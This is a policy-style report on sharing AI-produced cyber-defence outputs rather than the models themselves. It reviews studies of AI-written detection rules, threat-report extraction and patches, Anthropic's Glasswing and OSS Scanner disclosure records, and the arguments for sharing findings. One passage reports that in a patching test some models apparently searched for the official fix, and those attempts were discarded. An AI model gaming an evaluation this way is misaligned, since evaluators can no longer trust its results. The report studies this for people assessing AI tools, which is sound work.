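| RuleAutoPilot | gpt-oss-120b | 52% | 61% | 1.2 |
| OpenClaw | gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 58% | 2.1 |

RuleAutoPilot is built for this task, while Claude Code and OpenClaw are general-purpose coding agents. RuleAutoPilot first filters out routine traffic, then runs each draft rule and repairs or drops the ones that fail. With the same model, Claude Code's rules were about seven times as noisy as RuleAutoPilot's, so the software around the model matters a great deal to the people who read the alerts. The precision figures weight every recording equally, whereas the last column totals all alerts, so a few very noisy rules probably caused most of the excess.

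These scores somewhat understate how good the AI rules are, because a rule that detected the malware by a different but equally good sign would count as wrong, and no AI rule could score higher than the expert rules.

The models might also have seen the expert rules during training. *GenTI* (2026), a benchmark for rules against unseen attacks, criticizes current methods for largely regenerating rules similar to existing ones. Ur Rehman and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss-120b had memorized rules by using 1,116 recordings of malware that appeared after its training ended. The model's combined score for precision and recall was 0.53 on these recordings and 0.54 on the full set of 1,296, so memorization doesn't explain its results.

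On other samples from the same malware family, the gpt-oss-120b rules caught 57% of the relevant traffic, compared with 60% for the expert rules. This is the study's most encouraging finding for output-only sharing, because a recipient could expect such a rule to keep working on many samples that its producer never saw. Encryption is a bigger obstacle than unseen variants. The combined score fell from 0.61 on mostly unencrypted recordings to 0.36 on mostly encrypted ones, because the rules can't match encrypted text.

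Human rule-writers had a clearer lead in a test of email rules. For *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), Bertiger, Filar and colleagues tested ADÉ, an AI rule-writer that their company, Sublime Security, had built. They hid one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ, showed it one malicious email that the hidden rule would have caught, and had it write a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails. Adding up their results for 11 rules gives these totals:

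| | Human rules | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught | 3,345 | 740 |
| Harmless emails flagged | 66 | 16 |
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.9% |

The AI rules were as precise as the human rules but caught only 22% as many malicious emails. Much of the gap comes from two very broad human rules, and without those the AI rules caught 65% as many. The comparison favours the humans, who worked from a large collection of emails instead of a single example. ADÉ can run on any model, and Bertiger and colleagues don't name the one they used, so it is hard to say how much a newer model would help.

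The scoring formula also leaves out missed attacks. The AI rule for fake voicemail messages caught 6 emails and the human rule caught 304, yet the AI rule scored higher (0.92 against 0.83). If an agreement judged producers by precision alone, they could score well by sending very narrow rules.

Narrow rules seem to be common. In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025), 278 of 452 AI-written YARA rules had a precision of about 98%, but 80% of the rules matched fewer than ten malicious packages each. A producer can make up for this by writing more rules, which cost Sublime $1.51 to $5.13 each. However, each new rule can add false alarms on the recipient's network. *GRIDAI* (2025) describes a better approach, in which AI agents check whether a new attack is a variant of a known one and, if so, repair the old rule instead of adding another.

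Experts rate AI-written rules less highly than the scores might suggest. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues asked ten specialists to judge Suricata and Snort rules written by open-weight models. The rules were valid code, but the specialists considered them only partly deployable because many were too general and 12% contained logical errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters reliably wrote valid rules, while those with 4 billion or fewer were largely useless. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) also found that valid syntax does not distinguish strong rules from merely well-formed ones. A recipient that checks only whether a rule loads will therefore learn little about whether it works.

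### Reading threat reports

Much of what security companies know appears first in written reports, which someone must turn into indicators and rules. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma tested three leading models of the time on 350 such reports. The models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Showing them worked examples or training them further helped only partly.

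Overconfidence is a particular problem when the recipient can't question the producer. If an AI system gives nearly every STIX indicator a confidence of 90 out of 100, the scores don't help the recipient tell reliable indicators from unreliable ones.

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute the models' failures mainly to the evidence, because reports about one attack come from many sources, contradict each other and go out of date. Meng, Tang and colleagues also found that defences aimed at specific failures reduced those failures significantly, which suggests that a careful producer could do better than the 2025 results imply.

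*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of newer models, in which Microsoft researchers gave 16 model configurations threat reports and had them write detection rules. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1, including marks for intermediate steps such as finding the right report. For the rules themselves it earned 0.372 of a possible 0.65, or 57%. Its lists of attack methods had an average overlap of 0.50 with the correct lists, where 1 would be a perfect match. The tasks differed from those of Mezzi and colleagues, so the results can't show how much models improved in between, but they do show that this work was still difficult for strong models in early 2026.

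The models in this test could also search one to three days of logs from the systems under attack, see the field names, and try queries before submitting a rule. A foreign producer would lack this advantage.

Software can easily catch some extraction errors, such as invented addresses, by checking that every address in a list appears in the original report. But if a model listed a bank's real website as malicious because the report said attackers had imitated it, the address would pass that check, and someone would have to read the original sentence to catch the error.

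### Patches for six serious flaws

Of the three outputs, a working patch would leave the recipient with the least to do. The password-manager company 1Password tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. Each model wrote 540 patches for each flaw, or 6,480 in all. The instructions varied, and some gave wrong information about the flaw's cause. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports the test and defines success as closing every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaves. Both models graded every patch, and people reviewed disagreements, so the results depend partly on AI judgment.

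After removing 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix, the researchers got these results, published in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
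| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reports a 47% success rate, close to the sum of the first two rows. A hospital might not consider a patch successful if it closes the flaw but makes the software reject valid patient records.

The two models succeeded 31% of the time when given correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, and 15% of the time when given wrong information. An accurate vulnerability report therefore helps a great deal, but the models still failed most of the time with one.

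Many patches blocked the known attack without fixing the underlying flaw. One of the flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, which passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. Both models often disabled certain characters in the text instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which was the proper fix. An attacker might get past such a patch by using other characters. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile in this way. Keith Hoodlet told eSecurityPlanet, for *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, that about 17% addressed the root cause. He described this as a share of the successful patches, but he probably meant all patches, since removing a third of 26% leaves about 17%.

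The researchers chose these flaws for their difficulty. The official fixes all involved several files, functions or code paths, and the flaws' average severity was 9.1 out of 10. Hoodlet explains in Bressers's *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026) that they also wanted flaws too recent for the models to have memorised the fixes. The 26% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary flaws. Success also varied widely among the six flaws, so choosing different ones could have produced a very different average.

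### What newer models change

CyberScoop pointed out that 1Password had not tested newer models such as Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, did test GPT-5.6 Sol, on 213 flaws in programs written in C and C++. They checked whether each patch stopped the original crash, whether it stopped related crashes, and whether the program still handled harmless input correctly:

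| Model and coding agent | Stopped the original crash | Also stopped related crashes | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

Opus 4.8 did much better here than the two models' average in the 1Password study, so results depend heavily on the choice of flaws, the instructions and the grading. Newer models also do better. With the OpenHands agent, GPT-5 solved 42% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58%. Raising the spending limit for each task from $5 to $25 took GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex from 59.2% to only 61.5%.

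These flaws were also harder than average, because Shen and colleagues chose ones whose cause was in a different place from the crash. In an example from an older benchmark, the mistake was in the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, but the crash happened later, when the compiled program ran. An AI agent added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but similar commands could still cause one, and some programs would silently produce wrong results.

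A recipient that checked only whether a patch stopped the original crash would accept about 97 of every 100 patches from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 38 of those would be wrong. Shen and colleagues caught the wrong ones partly by comparing each program with a correctly patched version. A new flaw has no correct patch yet, so someone who knows the software has to decide how it should behave.

The best published result comes from OpenAI. *The defender's window is closing* reports that the company had to roll back only 0.53% of the AI-written fixes to its own systems. *SoK*, a review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) of evidence up to November 2026, treats this as expert-level patching. It rates publicly available models one step lower, meaning that most of their patches hold up but each still needs checking. The rollback rate is a generous measure, because engineers usually roll back a fix when it breaks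 something, so a harmless patch that left the flaw open could stay in place unnoticed.

OpenAI also had resources that output-only sharing would not provide. Its agents could read the code, run copies of the services, and test each patch for both security and normal behaviour. More than 250 people took part in the initial effort. The result shows what AI can do with full access to the systems it is repairing, so it is stronger evidence for giving a recipient a model or a hosted service than for sending patches from abroad.

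### Tuning rules to a network the producer cannot see

Rules have a similar problem, because a producer can test them only on traffic it has. Ur Rehman and colleagues tested for false alarms with recordings of harmless Windows programs running in an isolated test system. After this check, the average rule set raised an alert on only 0.006% of the recordings. But the recordings didn't include a ministry's backup jobs, old printers or locally written tax software. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* tested public rules on files from fresh Windows installations and popular applications, which would also leave out the tax software. Since attacks are rare, even a small rise in false alarms on the real network can make the true ones hard to find.

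Rules can also catch fewer attacks after being moved to another system. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), one set of rules caught 30 of 50 attacks in a test with artificial logs, but only 15 of the same 50 in a real monitoring system. The rules came from templates, so AI did not cause the drop.

The sensor's position also matters. If it sits between a ministry's DNS resolver and the internet, every lookup appears to come from the resolver, and an alert won't identify the infected computer. Two of the three practitioners whom Di Filippo and colleagues consulted before their main study called the network's layout essential information for writing a rule.

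A recipient can fix much of this without the model. Suppose a national CSIRT gets 500 new rules and runs them for a week without blocking anything. If 480 of them raise 100 alerts between them and the other 20 raise 6,000, switching off those 20 removes 98% of the alerts and keeps 96% of the rules. A simple script can count the alerts. An analyst should still look at a few alerts from each noisy rule, in case they come from a real outbreak. At five alerts per rule and ten minutes per alert, this review takes about 17 hours.

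A week is too long to wait when a phishing domain lasts five days. The CSIRT could instead run new rules against last week's stored traffic, which might take minutes. Storing all traffic is expensive and intrusive, but a log of domain lookups is small and would be enough to test rules like the one above.

This test finds noisy rules but doesn't distinguish a good quiet rule from a broken one. To solve that, the producer could send a short recording of the attack with each rule. The recipient would play the recording through its own sensor and check that the alert appears, which would expose a wrong `$HOME_NET` or a missing log field. But if nobody has patched the flaw yet, an attacker could learn how to exploit it from the recording, so the producer might have to leave the recording out.

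Feedback to the producer can also help, but its value depends on how much the recipient reveals. The producer can learn from a count of alerts that a rule is noisy, but not how to narrow it. RuleAutoPilot tried to repair rules that raised false alarms by using the harmless traffic that had triggered them. Even with this kind of detail, only half of its attempts to repair rules of all kinds succeeded (124 of 247). A ministry could send only the part of the traffic that matched the rule, such as a web address, but even that might reveal which systems it uses.

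The recipient could avoid sending anything by running a modest model itself. With RuleAutoPilot's software, gpt-oss-120b, which a state can run privately, scored 0.52 on the combined measure, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.66, so the private model provides much of the quality. The foreign producer could supply a rule, an explanation and a recording, and the local model could adapt the rule to local traffic. This arrangement seems the most promising, although the tests had models write rules from scratch and did not measure how well they adapt someone else's.

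There is less reason to trust a local model to triage the resulting alerts. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for AI intrusion detection as weak. They cite a security vendor that reported 80% precision over 120 days of real use, but also a test scenario in which AI triage missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. If the CSIRT in the earlier example, with two real intrusions a day, missed 40% of them, it would overlook about 290 a year, not far below the 365 it would miss if overworked analysts left half the matches unread.

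## AI findings already given away: the record since April 2026

In the controlled tests, researchers chose the flaws and graded the answers. Since April 2026, there has also been a public record of what happens when a producer sends out real findings. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and reports them to the people, often volunteers, who maintain each program. These maintainers get the findings without the model that produced them, so this is the closest existing case of output-only sharing at scale.

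The reports began alongside Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April, and people often use that name for both. Glasswing is closer to a hosted service. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 50 partners that had used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Quartz (2026) reports that partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, but since May have been free to share them with regulators, industry groups and the public. So a partner could now warn a national CSIRT about a flaw, though it doesn't have to.

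### From a suspected flaw to a fix

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts how many findings had reached each step by 2 November:

| Step | What happens | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A Claude model reports a crash or a suspected flaw | 37,966 |
| Review | One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw and rates its severity | 6,376, of which the firms confirmed 6,009 |
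| Report | The maintainers receive a description of the flaw | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Reply | The maintainers respond | 3,635 |
| Fix | The maintainers release corrected code | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without review by an outside firm, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. An outside firm had reviewed the other 1,862.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That precision is high, but it covers only 17% of all candidates, and the programme prioritises flaws that seem serious. The rate also counts a real flaw as correct even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

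Anthropic gives maintainers time to write a fix before it publishes the details of a finding. Until then, its public ledger identifies the finding only by a hash of the full description. After publication, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the description hasn't changed.

An AI agreement could use the same method to measure delay. If a producer published a hash as soon as it found a flaw, the recipient could later prove how long the producer had waited before sending the warning. This depends on prompt publication, but Anthropic has updated its ledger in occasional large batches, and the dates in it come from the company's own records.

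### Reports have grown faster than fixes

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures to a mailing list on open-source security. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded those for September, and his employer, the security company VulnCheck, had noted the number of candidates in its June analysis. Together with the latest dashboard, they give this series:

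| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 18% | 12% |

The September report count is a sum of ledger entries and may include duplicates that Anthropic later removed. If so, the share fixed by then was above 18%.

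The share doubled between May and November, but it fell after September because reports arrived much faster. Anthropic sent about seven a day between May and September and more than 40 a day after that. Maintainers released between three and four fixes a day in both periods. Similarly, the US Departments of Energy and Justice loaded about as many AIS indicators in 2024 as before, despite a tenfold rise in supply.

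Some of the newer reports will lead to fixes later, so the November share probably underestimates how many reports eventually help. Anthropic's May update, as quoted by the link blog skybrian, puts the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug at two weeks. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had reported by then. An average over those 75 leaves out the slow cases, which were still open.

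### Why VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much worse result from the same November data: 217 fixes from 37,966 findings. The percentage depends on which fixes one counts and what one divides them by:

| Fixes | Divided by | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 in the public ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
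| 629 on the dashboard | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629 on the dashboard | 5,087 reported findings | 12.4% |

Most of the gap arises because the denominator includes more than 30,000 candidates that had not yet reached any maintainer. VulnCheck's figure is useful for showing how little of the model's output has led to a fix so far, but it doesn't measure how often maintainers fix the flaws reported to them.

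The ledger also lists fewer fixes than the dashboard. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. This is probably because the ledger shows a finding only when its disclosure window closes, so a flaw that maintainers have already patched can still be listed there as only reported. VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low, since it found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that have a CVE number (an identifier in a worldwide public catalogue of flaws).

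Neither count includes what the Glasswing partners fix in their own products. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders see nothing when Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches a flaw. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from partners between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scanning between April and October. The part的 total comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. There is no matching figure for how many of these flaws the partners have fixed.

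VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement for its products, as Cornelißen notes. Cornelißen also has an interest, because he runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source software. He says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws his team reported in 15 projects, and he credits the team's checking of each report before sending it. His team sent an average of eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's seven or eight, so a smaller load per project can't explain the difference in fix rates. The checking might explain it, as might the age of the reports and the choice of projects.

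Parts of VulnCheck's criticism hold up whichever count one uses. About 4,450 reported findings had no known fix in November. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that three of its totals fell between October and November because many findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. Its count of unreviewed reports sent to maintainers fell from nearly 5,000 to 3,225, which suggests that about a third of the October reports were duplicates or later withdrawn.

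Waiting also makes findings less valuable. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He expected more such cases because other researchers were searching the same code.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A recipient who set priorities by Claude's ratings would have given nearly every finding high priority.

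VulnCheck also argues that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws. This could mean that the flaws weren't much use to attackers, or that defenders found and fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project. A better test would compare how often attackers exploited these flaws with how often they exploited similar ones that people found in the same programs.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain. The hashes only partly answer this complaint. They will eventually show what Anthropic knew, but outsiders can't judge a finding until its description is published. A state that received AI findings under an agreement would see the descriptions before the public, but it would have the same difficulty judging findings the producer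 withheld.

### Too few people at both ends

AI models are finding possible software flaws faster than people are reviewing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found more than 29,000 candidates in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that pace of about 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found nothing more. But by 2 November, the number of candidates had risen by more than 8,000, while the number reviewed had risen by a few hundred.

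Anthropic says it is also holding many flaws that it or the firms have confirmed, because it lacks the capacity to report them. More reviewers would help only until maintainers also had more reports than they could handle. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to slow down so that they could design patches. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

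Accuracy hasn't solved this problem for the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg, who leads the project, says that worthless AI reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026. The reports that replaced them are usually correct, but there are hundreds, all written with AI help and most far too long. In October he described the main maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit.

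Since 26 October, the curl project has responded by asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws against anyone who uses curl, so he limits the practice to less serious flaws.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic has set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. This can relieve some of the pressure by paying for AI work, such as reproducing a flaw or drafting a patch. But the credits don't directly pay maintainers to check whether AI-written patches are right, which is still necessary.

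### What happens when nobody reviews the reports

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October to address its own bottleneck. Maintainers who sign up get regular free scans of their code. AI agents cross-check the findings, and Anthropic then emails them to the maintainers without human review. According to *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), each report contains an explanation, a reproducer (a file or program that triggers the flaw) and, where possible, a proposed patch.

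The maintainers can also tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patch would be useful. Most threat feeds don't allow recipients to give this much guidance. Under an AI agreement, a state could give similar guidance without revealing its whole network, for example by asking for findings about a few programs that its hospitals depend on.

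Anthropic had penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, check 97 findings from an early version. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports the result, which is shown here beside the experience of two projects that received unreviewed reports:

| Who judged the reports | Reports | Real problems | Stricter test |
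|---|---|---|---|
| Testers working for Anthropic | 97 | 96 | 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting |
| Maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library | 74 | 72 | 5 received CVE numbers |
| Maintainers of curl | 45 | 41 | 5 were vulnerabilities |

Eleven of the testers' 97 findings were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. The testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. Their result is weak evidence about less serious findings, which can take up most of a maintainer's time.

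The curl reports were nearly all of that kind. On 5 November Anthropic sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once, rating 44 of them low and one medium. VulnCheck reported a few days later that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 it had published, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final count:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
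- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs, which are worth fixing but don't endanger users.
- Three were not bugs.
- One was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

By this count, 91% of the scanner's reports identified a real problem, and 11% identified a vulnerability. Part of the gap exists because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Even so, 80% of the scanner's reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

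wolfSSL and curl had similar results, though people cite wolfSSL as a success and curl as a failure. Only 7% of wolfSSL's reports had led to CVE numbers, compared with 11% of curl's. The wolfSSL developer Todd Ouska stressed that nearly all of wolfSSL's reports were valid, while VulnCheck stressed how few of curl's were vulnerabilities. The value of such a service depends on how much a project wants to know about minor bugs. Stenberg was glad to have bugs reported, but said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

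The scanner has also found at least one serious flaw in curl. A malicious server could send data that curl would write into memory it had already released, and in rare conditions the attacker could then run code on the user's computer. Stenberg called it one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. He thought a successful attack unlikely, but highly recommended the report and its reproducer. A recipient that left the programme to avoid minor findings would also lose reports like this one. Filtering by severity would avoid that loss, if the producer allowed it and rated severity well.

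OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, gives the most favourable account. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, even the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can check them immediately.

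All three projects have skilled maintainers, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Cornelißen objects that the service therefore helps those who need it least. A library that two people maintain in the evenings stays on the slower route, where its findings wait for a human reviewer, even if many other programs depend on it. The restriction is sensible, because 45 unreviewed reports could occupy two volunteers for months, but it means the good results come from unusually capable recipients.

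The terms also leave the risk with the maintainers. They must check every report and every patch themselves, keep the reports secret until they have fixed the flaw, and accept a $1,000 cap on Anthropic's total liability. Unreviewed reports have no deadline. A deadline would be unfair to a maintainer with dozens of doubtful findings, but without one, a report of a serious flaw can stay unread while the program's users know nothing about it.

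### A state usually has to wait for someone else's fix

Maintainers can act on a report because they control the code. A state usually runs software that others maintain, so it has to wait for their fix and then install it. The Anthropic record is therefore better evidence about software makers than about governments.

One flaw on Anthropic's list is in DHIS2, open-source software that health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage health data. An attacker could have used the flaw to send unauthorised commands to the database. The maintainers release the fix to everyone, so a ministry can benefit without any relationship with Anthropic. It still needs someone to notice the new version, check that local additions work with it and install it. Anthropic warns that its count of fixes doesn't show whether users have widely installed them.

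An invented timetable shows which part of the delay a state can control:

| Event | Day |
|---|---|
| The AI system finds the flaw | 0 |
| A reviewer confirms it and the maintainers receive the report | 60 |
| The maintainers release a fix | 74 |
| A ministry that updates weekly installs the fix | 81 at the latest |
| A ministry that updates twice a year installs the fix | Up to 257 |

The state has no influence over the first 74 days. The period after that is more dangerous, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw. AI makes the comparison easier. Stenberg has seen researchers feed curl's newly announced flaws to their models straight away to look for similar mistakes. A slow ministry could therefore be worse off after a large number of AI findings, since attackers can learn from each fix about a weakness in its unpatched systems.

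An agreement could give states the reports before a fix exists. Exploiting the serious curl flaw required an upload over a particular version of HTTP, so a CSIRT could have told government offices to use an older version for a few weeks. Other flaws have no such workaround, and each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. OSS Scanner's secrecy terms would prevent maintainers from giving a state such early warning.

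For code it owns, such as the tax office's twenty-year-old software, a state would be in the same position as a maintainer. But Anthropic's open-source scans can't reach private code, so the state would have to submit it to a service such as Claude Security, which now uses a newer Mythos model to scan customers' own code. Customers get the findings but "not the model itself", according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Because the customer chooses what to scan, this counts as a hosted service, even though only findings come back.

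Fixes to open-source software also reach states that have promised nothing. A state that refused to give up frontier AI could install the corrected version of DHIS2 on the same day as one that had agreed. An offer of vulnerability reports would be worth a concession only if it included something that other states don't get, such as early warnings, searches of the state's own software, or engineers to help its ministries install updates.

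## Findings, hosted service or model: the arguments

Policy researchers have written much about who should have access to advanced AI, but little about sharing only its findings. Two works address findings directly. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, includes a scheme that gives recipients only an AI system's results. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams, recommends releasing general-purpose patches openly, though it is about the United States. Other authors discuss access to AI or its use in defence, so applying their arguments to findings takes some inference.

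### Where finished findings fit

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that countries could share:

- Development resources, such as computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train models.
- Access to AI systems, through apps, programming interfaces or downloadable models.
- Financial proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from them.

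A detection rule written by an AI system is closest to access, though it doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. The recipient benefits from what a model can do but can't ask the model anything. The rule is also much less flexible than money, since a rule for one kind of mail server is useless to a state that doesn't use that kind.

Dennis and colleagues' closest example to output-only sharing is satellite tracking. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide, but it doesn't give them the sensors that collected the data. This works between rivals because both want to avoid collisions. States have some of the same reason to share cyber findings, since weak defences in one country endanger others. But hardly anyone gains from a satellite collision, whereas the intelligence agencies of the state producing the findings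 may be using the software flaw that a recipient wants to fix.

### Five challenges, applied to findings

Dennis and colleagues list five challenges for any plan to share AI's benefits. They were thinking of sharing access, resources and money, but each challenge also applies to sharing findings.

Sharing a finding may be redundant once anyone can download a model that could make the same discovery. Attackers could use that model to find the flaw too, so the recipient has only until then to act. *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare article by Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), puts the lag between the leading models and downloadable ones at about eight months. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an IAPS memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones.

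In the earlier timetable, a ministry that updated weekly installed a fix by day 81, and one that updated twice a year could take until day 257. If downloadable models lagged by eight months, the first ministry would have the fix more than five months before attackers could use such a model to find the flaw, but the second could be two weeks too late. If the lag were three months, even the first would have only ten days to spare. Findings therefore help slow recipients the least, and these recipients would gain more from help installing updates.

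Sharing may also be intractable because it requires costly actions that governments and companies have little incentive to take. Recipients have reason to doubt promises of generosity, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023. Findings are easier to share than money or computing power because sending an existing report to one more state costs almost nothing. But Dennis and colleagues also warn that one resource is often of little use without others, and this is true of findings. Shadowserver's reports were free, yet some national teams needed years of outreach and training before they could use them.

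Findings have their greatest advantage on the third challenge, added risk. Nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. Dennis and colleagues also cite modelling in which sharing technology narrows the gap between states and tempts the state that is behind to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. A list of malicious domains doesn't help anyone train a model, though reports of unpatched flaws are riskier to share.

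Leading states may withhold some findings for geopolitical reasons. CSIS notes that US national security agencies have occasionally kept previously unknown flaws secret for intelligence work. It recommends that the government not do this with flaws it discovers while reviewing new AI models, because Chinese models could soon find the same ones. This is good advice for a producer of AI findings too, but a recipient could not check whether the producer followed it.

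The last challenge is coercion. A leading state could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. It could also wait until a recipient depended on its help and then threaten to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken promise can leave a recipient worse off than if it had never relied on the help. This danger would grow over the life of an AI agreement. The producer could stop sending findings within a day, but a state whose AI researchers had moved abroad would need years to rebuild its own programme.

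### What findings have in their favour

Security is the main reason to send findings instead of the system. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricted models are valuable targets, and that their safety depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner with access. If a hundred governments had accounts, an attacker would only need to break into the least secure one. With output-only sharing, an attacker who broke into a recipient's systems would get the findings stored there, but not the ability to produce more.

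Sharing findings could also start quickly, because the formats and software already exist and most states have a national team to receive the findings. A producer could begin by sending a list of domains while the parties negotiated the harder terms.

Giving states findings costs less than giving them tools when many of them use the same products. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt report that Anthropic's Mythos model costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. If a thorough search of one firewall product cost $50,000, a hundred states searching it separately would spend $5 million and find mostly the same flaws, while one producer could search it once and tell them all. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant, which found that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, such as firewalls. A few manufacturers sell these devices worldwide,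 so a small state would get much of the benefit without a search tailored to it.

The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 shows how widely a single finding can help. According to Chatham House, the malware spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted English hospitals until a young researcher found a kill switch. The hospitals benefited from this finding without needing the researcher's skills or tools.

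The same reach can spread mistakes. Ee and Kraprayoon mention the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. If a producer sent a bad blocking rule to a hundred governments at once, the rule could cut off the same legitimate service in all of them. The producer could reduce this risk by sending each rule to a few volunteers first, but the other states would then get it a few hours later.

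### What findings alone leave out

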